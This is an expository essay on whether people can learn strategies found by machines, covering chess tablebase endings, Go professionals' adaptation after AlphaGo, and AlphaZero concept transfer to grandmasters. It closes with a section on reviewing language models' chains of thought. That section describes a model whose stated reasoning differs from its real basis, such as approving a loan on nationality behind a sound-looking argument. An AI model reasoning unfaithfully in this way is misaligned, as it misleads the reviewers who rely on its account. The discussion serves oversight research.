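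A reviewer should take seriously the risk that a correct but overlong explanation will make a person feel better informed but judge worse. Testing the person on new cases, with and without the explanation, would show whether her judgment suffers.

### Why a failed search for a rule proves so little

Mathematicians measure the complexity of a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure every chess tablebase is simple, because a short program containing the rules of chess and the method of working backward from checkmate will print the whole table, given enough time. So even the 262-move win has a short description, but no person could carry out the computation it describes.

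No general method can find the shortest description, even with unlimited time. Suppose a program could calculate the length of the shortest description of any data. A second program could then use it to go through all possible pieces of data in order and print the first one whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. But the second program would be far shorter than a million bits, and it would be a description of that data, which is a contradiction.

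This leaves a gap, because a rule for people also has to work quickly. With a limit on both length and running time, a computer could in principle try every rule and compare each one with the table. But there are about 10^301 rules of 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 characters of text, so the search is infeasible for a rule as long as a useful paragraph.

Smaller searches can definitively rule out some descriptions. A computer could show, for example, that no decision tree with at most three questions from a fixed list of features plays an ending correctly. But the result holds only for that list. Somebody may add a feature that nobody had thought of, as chess players did when they noticed that a pawn ending often depends on whether the two kings face each other with one square between them. Naming such a pattern may shorten a rule from a page to a line.

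One successful search proves that people can follow a strategy, but failed searches, however many, don't prove that they can't. A reviewer who calls a strategy unfollowable should therefore record who tried, what features and explanations they had, and how long they worked. Roycroft's attempt to learn an ending from its table makes such a record possible for one case.

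## Testing whether people can learn perfect chess endings

With a tablebase, a tester can give a person a won position, have a computer defend perfectly, and compare each of the person's moves with the best one. In few subjects can skill be measured so exactly. The endings also vary widely in difficulty. The longest win takes 31 moves with a queen against a rook, 66 with two bishops against a knight, 71 with a queen against two bishops, and 262 with a rook and knight against two knights. There is less evidence about the longer wins because people have put far more effort into learning the shorter ones.

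### Walter Browne's two games

Chess players knew in the 18th century that a queen beats a rook, and in 1895 Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book on the ending. Most players still thought the win was easy. In 1978 Walter Browne tried to win it against Belle, a chess computer that Thompson had built with his colleague Joe Condon. Belle played the rook's side using Thompson's table. Browne could have won from the starting position in 31 moves. He had 50, because the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. After 45 moves he saw that he would not win in time and conceded the draw.

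Browne studied the ending and came back later that month to play from a different position. This time he won the rook on move 50, according to Rubery in *Mark Rubery Chess*. Two games are weak evidence, and the second position may have been easier, but after a few weeks of work he did beat a perfect defence, though only just. Peter Leko, the 14-year-old who worked out the same ending in bed, did so in one night.

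The ending was much harder to win against perfect defence. Friedel reports that Kasparov, then 20, reached it against Viktor Korchnoi in a world championship qualifying match in 1983, and Korchnoi resigned ten moves after the queen appeared. He also reports that Artur Yusupov, one of the strongest players in the world, could not beat the table within 50 moves when a spectator fetched him to settle a one-dollar bet. A method that beats strong human opponents may be much simpler than one that beats every possible defence.

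The last stage of the win is easy to explain. François-André Philidor described the key position in 1777. White has a king on c6 and a queen on a5, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on b7, and Black is to move. Every move loses the rook or allows mate. Some examples:

| Black's move | White's answer |
|---|---|
| Rook to b2 or g7 | Queen to e5, attacking the king and the rook at once |
| Rook to e7 | Queen to b4, attacking both |
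| Rook to h7 | Queen checks on e5, a1 and b1, and the last check attacks both |
| King to c8 | Queen to a6, so that the rook cannot move without exposing the king |

If it is White's turn in this position, White has to pass the turn to Black. White does this by checking with the queen on e5 and then a1 before returning it to a5. Black's king steps aside and comes back, so the position is the same but Black has to move. Browne also relied on this kind of squeeze. The chess.com user DavidMMIX notes in *Browne v Belle* that for the last 16 moves of the second game, Belle was repeatedly in positions where having to move was a disadvantage.

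Getting to Philidor's position is harder. In his book *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, the English grandmaster John Nunn used the table to divide the win into four phases. The attacker first drives the enemy king toward the edge, then breaks down three defences, with the rook on the fourth, then the third, then the second row from that edge. Nunn thinks a strong player can work out how to break the second-row defence during a game, but has to know the method for the third row beforehand. Against the third-row defence, White's queen already seems to dominate the board, and the winning move takes it to a more distant square. The rook then has no safe square left on its row, so Black's king has to retreat. Learning two model positions is enough to break this defence.

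Many grandmasters failed at an ending that takes up a few pages in a textbook because they were missing one idea that looks wrong at first. Part of the strategy was still undiscovered. After Thompson built the table, people found the missing part and wrote it down. They did not have to copy the table's play exactly, and teachers sometimes recommend a slightly longer win because it is more systematic and so easier to remember.

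### Roycroft and the two bishops

Roycroft chose a much harder ending for his experiment. He edited *EG*, a quarterly magazine about chess endings, and had studied them all his life, though he described himself as a strong player, not a master. He had already learned one difficult ending, the winning side of rook against knight. In 1980 Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested his claim to have mastered it, and he played perfectly.

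The new ending was two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position that seemed to save the defender. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king close by, and the attacker apparently cannot break through. For more than a century chess writers agreed that a defender who reached this position could draw. In 1972 Roycroft showed that the attacker can drive the defender out of the corner, but he thought the defender could set up the same position in another corner.

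At Roycroft's suggestion, Thompson computed the whole ending. In 1983 the two men announced that White wins from all but a few exceptional positions. Roycroft then took one sample win of the maximum length and tried to divide it into phases:

| Phase | What happens | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a king or bishop that Black has hemmed in | About 12 |
| 2 | White slowly forces Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz defence | About 14 |
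| 3 | White reaches one of four positions that force Black's king out and stop it from rebuilding the defence in any corner | About 8 |
| 4 | Black fights for space and often seems close to safety, but ends up at the edge near a corner | More than 20 |
| 5 | White wins the knight | About 12 |

Phase 3 settles the question that Roycroft left open in 1972. A player who knows the four positions has a target and a reason to aim for it. The old defence was a *pseudo-fortress*, a term Roycroft adopted for a defence that looks permanent but that White can break. In Phase 4 the player has no such target. No textbook covered this phase, and Roycroft wrote that it involved "excruciating slowness and mystery". He could not explain it, though it is the longest phase and makes up about a third of the win.

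In October 1984 he began the experiment that he reported in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), which Michie and Hayes-Michie attached to their own report. He first studied the ending for months with any help he liked except the database, apart from twelve variations that he already had from it. Then he played ten test positions against perfect defence. He next had unlimited access to the database, which showed him all the best moves in any position and how many moves remained, but he had to work out for himself what the moves were for. Finally he took a second test.

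| | After private study | After free use of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Positions won | 8 | 7 |
| Positions not won | 2 | 2, both abandoned |
| Positions voided | 0 | 1 |
| Move-efficiency | 38% | 51.4% |

Move-efficiency measures how close his play came to the database's, with 100 percent for perfect play. It rose noticeably, while the share of positions he won hardly changed. Eight wins out of ten give a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 97 percent for his true success rate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the database made him more likely to win. With only one player, the gain in efficiency may also be partly luck.

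The test shows that a person can win most of the time in an ending that experts had misjudged for 132 years, while playing far from perfectly. Roycroft had picked the ending because he thought nobody could master it thoroughly without help. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but had not mastered all of it.

Nobody tested a second player on Roycroft's explanations, so it is unknown whether he could have passed this skill on. Michie and Hayes-Michie also warned that the more complex a skill is, the more of it is intuition that experts cannot put into words. Roycroft may have played phase 4 better than he could describe it, in which case he had learned part of the strategy by practice.

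### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted an ending even less accessible to people, so they moved on to queen against two bishops. They hoped a machine would eventually extract concepts from the table and teach them to experts, but first they wanted to know what concepts strong players would find unaided. Roycroft sent thirteen strong players a 71-move win, the longest possible in this ending, and asked them to describe its main features, as phases or in any other way. He enclosed his five phases for the two bishops as a model.

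The report calls all thirteen "Grandmasters", but its list gives only four of them that title, including Nunn. Three people replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. The report prints the replies without names.

The first expert found no phases, only some recurring features. For example, White has to keep Black out of a known drawing position, and the queen often makes a sudden long move to control an important square. He also asked how White would win if Black had played differently at move 33 or 34, which suggests he could describe the moves on the page but not work out how to win against different ones.

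The other two did find phases, but they put the boundaries in different places:

| Expert | Phases by move number | How the expert described them |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1–5, 6–24, 25–60, 61–71 | Dodge checks, bring the king to the centre, keep Black out of the drawing position, finish off a king trapped at the edge |
| Third | 1–10, 11–43, 44–71 | Free the king, squeeze Black's pieces from both sides, push them into a corner like a sheepdog |

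The second and third experts, both strong players, did not agree on any of the boundaries between stages, which suggests that the win has no natural stages. The second expert also thought the advance of White's king was essential, while the third compared the king to a shepherd who watches the dog do the work. Both descriptions could still be useful, but neither expert was asked to win the ending, so we don't know whether either description would help anyone to play it.

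The second expert had thought about this problem himself. He picked out several kinds of short manoeuvre in the win, all of them familiar to him, though he admitted that he might have missed others because they were unfamiliar. He could not find a rule for choosing the right manoeuvre at the right time, and he suspected that there wasn't one. He also questioned the phases that annotators put into such a win, asking "are they really there?" He added that a player doesn't need the shortest win, only an organised procedure that works. He thought that players had already learned a simple and useful fact from the computer, that the ending is a win unless Black reaches one particular type of position. A player who knows this will keep trying where she might once have agreed to a draw.

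We can't conclude much from the ten missing replies. The letter asked busy people for an unusual piece of written work, and some may not have had the time. Michie and Hayes-Michie supposed that the complexity of the problem had awed the players.

The machine's side of the project was at a much earlier stage. Stephen Muggleton's program CIGOL was meant to invent useful concepts from raw positions. Its test problem was to recognise illegal positions with a king and rook against a king, such as those where the two kings stand next to each other. In one session the user entered two such positions, one with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5, and the other with the white king on c5 and the black king on d6. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was far too general, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation, which held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and the user named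 it "adjacent". CIGOL had found a real concept without being given it, but this concept was very far from anything that would explain a 71-move win.

### Wins of hundreds of moves

The longest wins grew quickly as computers handled more pieces. These were the records that ChessBase (2022) listed, with the kings left out of the descriptions:

| Pieces | Ending | Moves | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
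| 4 | Queen against rook | 31 | Capture of the rook, or mate |
| 5 | Two knights against a pawn | 115 | Mate |
| 6 | Rook and knight against two knights | 262 | Mate |
| 7 | Queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 | Change of material |
| 7 | Queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight | 549 | Mate |
| 8 | Longest among endings without pawns | 584 | Change of material |

The two seven-piece records are closely related. In the 549-move win, White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, which produces the ending in the row above. Some people had expected eight-piece endings to include wins of more than 1,000 moves, so 584 was a slight disappointment.

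The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the six-piece records and found the moves incomprehensible. He thought a grandmaster would play these endings no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. This is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody plays them perfectly, because it implies that grandmasters lack even partial mastery.

One informal test supports him. Friedel visited the training camp where Kasparov and four of the world's best analysts were preparing for a world championship match, and showed them two positions from the middle of a win of about 200 moves. White needed eight exact moves to get from one to the other, and any slip would have allowed a draw. Friedel asked them only to say which position came first. After a few minutes they laughed and said it was impossible to tell, because the two positions looked equivalent.

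A player who understood even the general direction of the win should be able to answer this question, and answering it takes far less time than playing the ending out. But a guess on a single pair is right half the time, and a few minutes is very little study. A tester could learn more by using many pairs from unfamiliar wins, before and after training. Somebody who guessed on 20 pairs would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. A trained player who did that well would have learned something about the direction of the win, even if she still couldn't carry it out.

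The length of a win can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for people to learn. The longest win with five pieces, in the ending of two knights against a pawn, takes 115 moves, 44 more than the win for which the three anonymous experts tried and failed to agree on a plan. Yet the composer Alexey Troitsky analysed two knights against a pawn in depth long before tablebases existed, and the French endgame expert André Chéron extended his work. When computers solved the ending, they confirmed much of what the two had found. A long win can be easier to follow than a shorter one if only the long win consists of stages with recognisable goals.

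Krabbé may be right about the six-piece wins, but he based his verdict on reading through the moves, and Friedel's test lasted minutes. No published attempt to learn the 262-move win seems to come close to Roycroft's months of study, with tests before and after. Before Browne studied queen against rook, a spectator could have been similarly pessimistic about that ending.

### How much of an ending a person has learned

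Nunn also studied many endings other than queen against rook. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books based on Thompson's databases. In *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, Haworth and Velliste (1998) say that the books cover more than twenty endings and show how players can use the databases to correct old theory, identify new concepts and simplify what they know. Haworth and Velliste list a complete theory of two bishops against a knight among the possible results. Nunn was confident that people would keep finding explanations in "more human friendly terms".

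Finding out whether a good book has taught its readers to win the endings would require testing them on new positions, and the choice of positions matters a great deal. In king and pawn against king, according to Haworth and Velliste, White can win about 62,470 of the positions with White to move. In about 52,040 of these, or 83 percent, White needs at most five moves to mate or to turn the pawn into another piece. The longest wins need 19 moves, and there are only three positions of that length. A learner who could win only the short ones would therefore average 83 percent on random samples of these winning positions, and might never be given one she couldn't win.

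Haworth and Velliste also suggest a way to learn an ending in steps, which would make it possible to measure partial mastery precisely. A player starts with all positions that are one move from the goal, then adds those that are two moves away, and so on. Once she can win every position in one group, she can master the next by learning only how to get from its new positions into the group she already knows. The groups have no gaps, because the best moves from any position in a group lead only to positions in the same group or an easier one.

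For the six-piece record this would mean more than 200 steps, and nobody knows whether a few ideas would cover most of them or whether each would need its own list of exceptions. Roycroft's phases suggest that the difficulty is probably uneven. He could give a clear goal for phase 3 and a simple one for phase 5, but the more than 20 moves between them were mysterious. A player with his knowledge could be reliable in phases 3 and 5 but lost in between.

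People can learn to handle some parts of a machine's strategy and not others, so calling the whole strategy followable or unfollowable is too coarse. Of the people who made a serious attempt, Browne and Leko learned enough to win a difficult ending, and Roycroft won most of his test games in a harder one after months of work. None of them needed to play like the table. Someone reviewing a machine's plan could work out which situations a trained person handles well, how much training that took, and where the person's skill fails. The reviewer could then rely on human understanding in the parts that people have mastered and ask for other evidence in the rest.

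## Testing whether people can learn moves found by self-play

Go has no tablebase, and neither does chess with most of the pieces still on the board, so testers have to use a strong program's choice of move as the standard. The attack on KataGo showed that this choice can be badly wrong. Researchers have still measured how professional Go players changed after AlphaGo, and have tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to some of the best chess players in the world.

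### A closer look at move 37

AlphaGo played black in its second game against Lee Sedol. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Wired's description of move 37, when AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, just beneath a lone white stone.

The move resembles what Go players call a *shoulder hit*. The new stone sits diagonally next to the opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, and pushes the opponent toward the edge. The player gains influence in the centre but gives the opponent territory along the edge. Players normally make this move close to the edge, where it gives away little territory, but AlphaGo made it farther out.

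One commentator thought the move was a mistake and another called it "a very strange move", according to the press reports in *Chasm of comprehension*, a 2017 essay. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, as if the person relaying the moves had misclicked. Lee had left the room, and he took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

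Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, was also incredulous at first, but he soon came to find the move beautiful. He had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and had played it repeatedly in the five months since. According to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 in that time, and he said the experience had shown him things he had not seen before. His ranking could have risen for other reasons, but practising against the program may have helped him appreciate the move sooner than other experts did.

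KataGo's main developer has looked at the position with stronger, more recent programs, and their evaluation hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good. The developer disagrees with most of the usual story, in which the move decided the game and experts understood it once someone had explained it. Lee said afterwards that he had not felt ahead at any moment of the game, which also makes a single turning point unlikely. Google DeepMind wrote that the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred moves later. That may still be true, because a stone can prove useful without having been the only good move.

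The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search. This is compatible with AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000, which was an estimate of how often a person would play the move. KataGo's figure reflects how highly the network rates the move after training on KataGo's own searches.

The move is hard to explain for a different reason. A player has to judge whether the shapes it produces will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, given everything else on the board. The sequences that can follow it are simple, and the resulting shapes are obvious to a good player. But the developer expects that neither people nor programs can settle their value by calculation alone, and doubts that anyone can usefully put the reason for the move into words. Many bad moves also give Black influence in the centre, so knowing that this move does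 so is not enough to tell a player when to play it. The developer thinks professionals who would consider the move today have mostly trained their intuition by practising with programs and facing opponents who do the same.

If that is right, move 37 is an example of a strategy that people learn through practice rather than explanation. The developer is a strong amateur who relies on the judgment of programs, so this is informed opinion, not proof. A direct test would show professionals similar boards and ask them to distinguish those where a shoulder hit so far from the edge is good from those where it is bad. No one seems to have published such a test. Professionals may have stopped finding the move strange without being able to tell when it works.

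### What professional players took up

At first, watching AlphaGo's games taught people little. In 2017 DeepMind released 55 games the program had played against itself. The Chinese professional Shi Yue said they were how he imagined games from far in the future. Redmond said many players more or less gave up on the openings because it was so hard to "attach a story" to what AlphaGo was doing.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compares 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean Go professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020 with the moves that the open-source program Leela Zero picked in the same positions. Leela Zero also estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves, and the difference between the estimates is the *Human-AI Gap*. For example, a player whose move leaves a 49 percent chance of winning when the program's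 move would have left 52 percent has a gap of 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points. Winners' moves had smaller gaps than losers' moves, so the measure seems to track skill.

The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, and clearly narrowed only after Leela Zero was released to the public in October 2017. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves. With Leela Zero, a player could try any alternative, see how the program would answer it, and watch the estimated chance of winning change. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the program's "reasoning process" rather than its actions.

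That phrase can mislead, because Leela Zero shows numbers and continuations, not reasons in words. The result fits equally well with players having learned by practice, since they could now get immediate feedback on every mistake. KataGo's developer thinks this feedback has probably helped professionals more than any big change in strategy.

Professionals who were doing military service without access to the programs did not improve over the same period. Access to the programs is therefore a more likely cause of the other players' improvement than having had more time to absorb AlphaGo's games, although the soldiers presumably also had less time for Go. The review *Computers and chess masters* cites another study, by Choi and colleagues, in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

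The Korean players improved only in the first 50 moves of a game, which typically lasts 212. From move 51 to move 140 they played no better than before. So they learned something about openings but apparently not how to play the middle of the game, where their moves were furthest from the program's.

Players changed which corner sequences they use in the opening. One common sequence starts when a player has a stone four rows in from both edges of a corner and the opponent plays inside it, three rows in from both edges. An amateur who often sees this sequence says that AlphaGo changed how people continue it and that other versions have disappeared. He says players at his level dropped those versions because they had been told the moves were bad, and that they lack the skill to understand every nuance, so here at least, people are copying.

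The new openings may matter less than they seem to. In early 2017 a version of AlphaGo won 60 games in a row against strong players, many of whom were already in serious trouble by the end of the opening. KataGo's developer doubts that players would fall so far behind in the opening as often today, and says people make such large mistakes later that a small opening advantage seldom decides the game. People are still far behind the programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The rating formula predicts that a player rated 3,900 would beat AlphaGo Zero in about one game in 1,600.

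### Understanding or imitation

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) provide the broadest evidence on whether professionals merely copied, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to evaluate each move with 10,000 simulated continuations. They scored a move's quality as 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gave up compared with KataGo's choice.

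A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game in the collection. A game that leaves known sequences at move 10 therefore scores 50. The score should fall over time because the collection of known sequences keeps growing. Quality was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty also rose sharply.

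The researchers then compared each game's first new move with the other moves, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. These are the average qualities, in percentage points, relative to a familiar move from before 2016:

| | Before AlphaGo's win | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as the others. Before AlphaGo, new moves were usually worse than known ones. Afterwards, they were only very slightly worse on average. The figures don't show that novelty caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open.

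A player who had memorised a program's moves would also produce games that look both better and newer. The researchers therefore tested this explanation in five ways:

- They removed the 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games had left every known sequence, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
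- They looked at replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised line would have run out. These improved too.
- They examined only the new moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and novelty had still risen.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's win, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed.

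These tests make it hard to believe that players only memorised long sequences, but they don't rule out memorising shorter ones. A Go opening usually develops separately in the four corners, so a player can meet a position that nobody has seen before and still answer with a corner sequence learned from a program. The first test also has a weakness, because it would count a move copied from another program, or from KataGo's list of good alternatives, as different from KataGo's choice.

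*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* supports the opposite view. Researchers replayed games from the past 300 years with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero and found that human moves matched the program's more and more often over that period, with a steep rise since 2017. The paper suggests that this is because people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. Both accounts could be partly right, since a player may copy a corner sequence, use it in hundreds of games, and gradually learn when it works. But no one asked the professionals in these studies to explain their moves, so we cannot tell from the records how much they understood.

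High-quality moves may not be the player's own. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online match. Shin and colleagues found that her average gap over the first 50 moves in that match was 1.02 percentage points, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 matches. Someone who saw only the moves might have thought she had suddenly learned a great deal.

### Looking for concepts inside AlphaZero

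Researchers can look for ideas in a program's network and try to teach them to people, instead of waiting for people to pick them up from its games. This work started with ideas that people already had. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined whether human chess concepts appear inside AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. In a *probe*, researchers take positions where they know whether a concept is present and check whether a simple formula can detect it from the activations. McGrath and colleagues found many strong correspondences with human concepts, none of which had been in the network when training began.

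A program can contain human concepts without relying on them to choose its moves. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a different program, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones, which contribute more to its strength. Researchers have to name a concept before they can test for it, so probes for known concepts cannot identify what the deeper layers use instead.

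In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that nobody had named. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Both versions were strong, so a concept that distinguishes them probably appeared late in training and is unlikely to be elementary.

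In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. If a concept is the reason for the preference, some combination of activations should be higher all along the preferred line than along a rejected one. The researchers look for a list of weights, **v**, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the position's score for the concept. They then solve this problem:

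minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and the rejected line, respectively. Minimising the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, which leaves out irrelevant activations. The problem is *convex*, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

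A made-up layer with three activations shows how this works. (As written above, the condition would also allow weights that are all zero, so the example asks for a gap of at least 1.)

| Position | First activation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, step 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Preferred line, step 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Rejected line, step 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

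Only the first activation is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so the solver gives it a weight of 0.5 and the others zero. The preferred line then scores 1.5 against 0.5 at the first step and 2 against 1 at the second. One of the real layers has 16,384 activations. The researchers also compare the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off a move or more later. This adds conditions and makes the weights less likely to mix several ideas. For plans meant to avoid something, they reverse the inequality.

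Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter used earlier versions of AlphaZero as students. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves in positions showing the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

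The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations from positions in human games and in AlphaZero's games, and extracted basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if, for every number of patterns they tried, the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced its weights more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 survived both filters.

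In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, which is further evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. But a direction does not necessarily correspond to an idea. The filter selects concepts that human games express poorly in AlphaZero's network, and a grandmaster might still know such a concept under another description.

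### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The researchers then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, could learn the surviving concepts. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster received three or four concepts that no one else received, and each test had four puzzles per concept.

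First, the players chose moves in the puzzles without help. Next, they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and final stages, and never named or described a concept to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
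|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

All four improved, though they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. If each concept counts once, whole-number changes that follow this pattern of rises and falls and add up to 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32. With that larger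 error, the gain is still encouraging but much less certain. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which tempts Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's king has lost some protection. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, nominally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and stand better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

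Provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen are both old ideas in chess, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who called an idea from another puzzle for the same concept useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that they cannot say exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They connected the concept to known ones in a graph, which linked it to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but this is only a rough indication of its meaning. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles for the concept to solving two of four.

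The Lichess post questions whether the players were missing a concept. Strong players often see an idea but reject it because they miss one move when calculating, and weighing several ideas against each other can be harder than finding them. This is plausible for the bishop puzzle, where the solution depends on a queen sacrifice four moves later. But it explains the low first scores better than the improvement, since a short study session is unlikely to have made world-class players better at calculating.

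A more serious problem is that the experiment had no control group. The players may have learned only that the answers tended to be quiet, odd-looking moves, and started to distrust their first instinct. The researchers mention this possibility but think that players of this class, who routinely look for such moves, are less likely to be affected. They could have checked by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the second test, but they made this kind of comparison only with their student networks. Kramnik had also co-written the earlier paper by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the players already knew AlphaZero's chess well.

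The filters removed concepts that another network could not readily learn, so the result does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The 97.6 percent is not an estimate of what people cannot learn, either. Many of the rejected concepts may have been ordinary ones that the student already knew or patterns that applied to a single position, and a person might learn some concepts from examples even when a network does not.

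Even if the gains are real, the players learned from examples, and nobody asked them to teach a colleague what they had learned. The experiment can therefore show at most that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas by practice. The players may also have learned less than they could have, because they got only four examples per concept, had limited time, and could not try other moves against the program. The Korean professionals improved when they could try other moves against a program.

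### Choosing well without the machine

A convincing test still requires the learner to choose moves in new positions without the program, and the bishop puzzle suggests how to pick those positions. Two boards can differ only in whether a pawn stands on h6 or h7, yet the queen sacrifice works on one and loses on the other. Someone who has learned only that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice queens will get one of them wrong. Researchers could also use pairs like this to find out whether professionals know when to play a move like move 37.

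The scoring should allow for several good moves. Schut and colleagues counted any answer other than AlphaZero's as wrong, although a grandmaster might have found one just as good. Scoring each move by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning, as in the Go studies, would give equally good moves equal credit. A second program, trained differently, should check the evaluations, because learners would otherwise get credit for copying the first program's mistakes.

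The tester also needs enough puzzles and a comparison group that studies unrelated solutions for the same amount of time. If the true success rates were 25 percent without the relevant training and 47 percent with it, each group would need to give about 70 answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Several answers from one person are not fully independent, so the number needed is higher. Four world-class players can hardly supply that many, because each puzzle takes so long. A larger group of ordinary grandmasters could, and those who did well could then try to explain the idea to players who had never seen the program's moves.

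## Judging a model's own account of its strategy

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero saw only its moves and had to work out the reasons themselves. A language model can give reasons in words. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering, and a reviewer can read it to see why the model chose a plan.

A model may give clear, sensible reasons for a plan that are not why it chose the plan. A language model writes text piece by piece, calculating each new piece from everything before it. Its answer can depend on the reasoning it has written out, but also directly on the question or on calculations inside the network that never appeared as words. For example, a model could write a sound financial argument for approving a loan but approve it because of the applicant's nationality.

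A reviewer needs to ask whether people can follow the model's stated reasoning, whether that reasoning led to the answer (which researchers call *faithfulness*), and whether it predicts what the model will do in other cases. Each question needs its own check, because a clear account can be unfaithful and a faithful one can be too vague to predict anything.

### Working that switches between languages

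The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in maths, coding and logic, rewarding only correct answers and a fixed layout. DeepSeek says it left the working unconstrained because human ways of reasoning might hold the model back (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek thinks the mixing may have occurred because the underlying model had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

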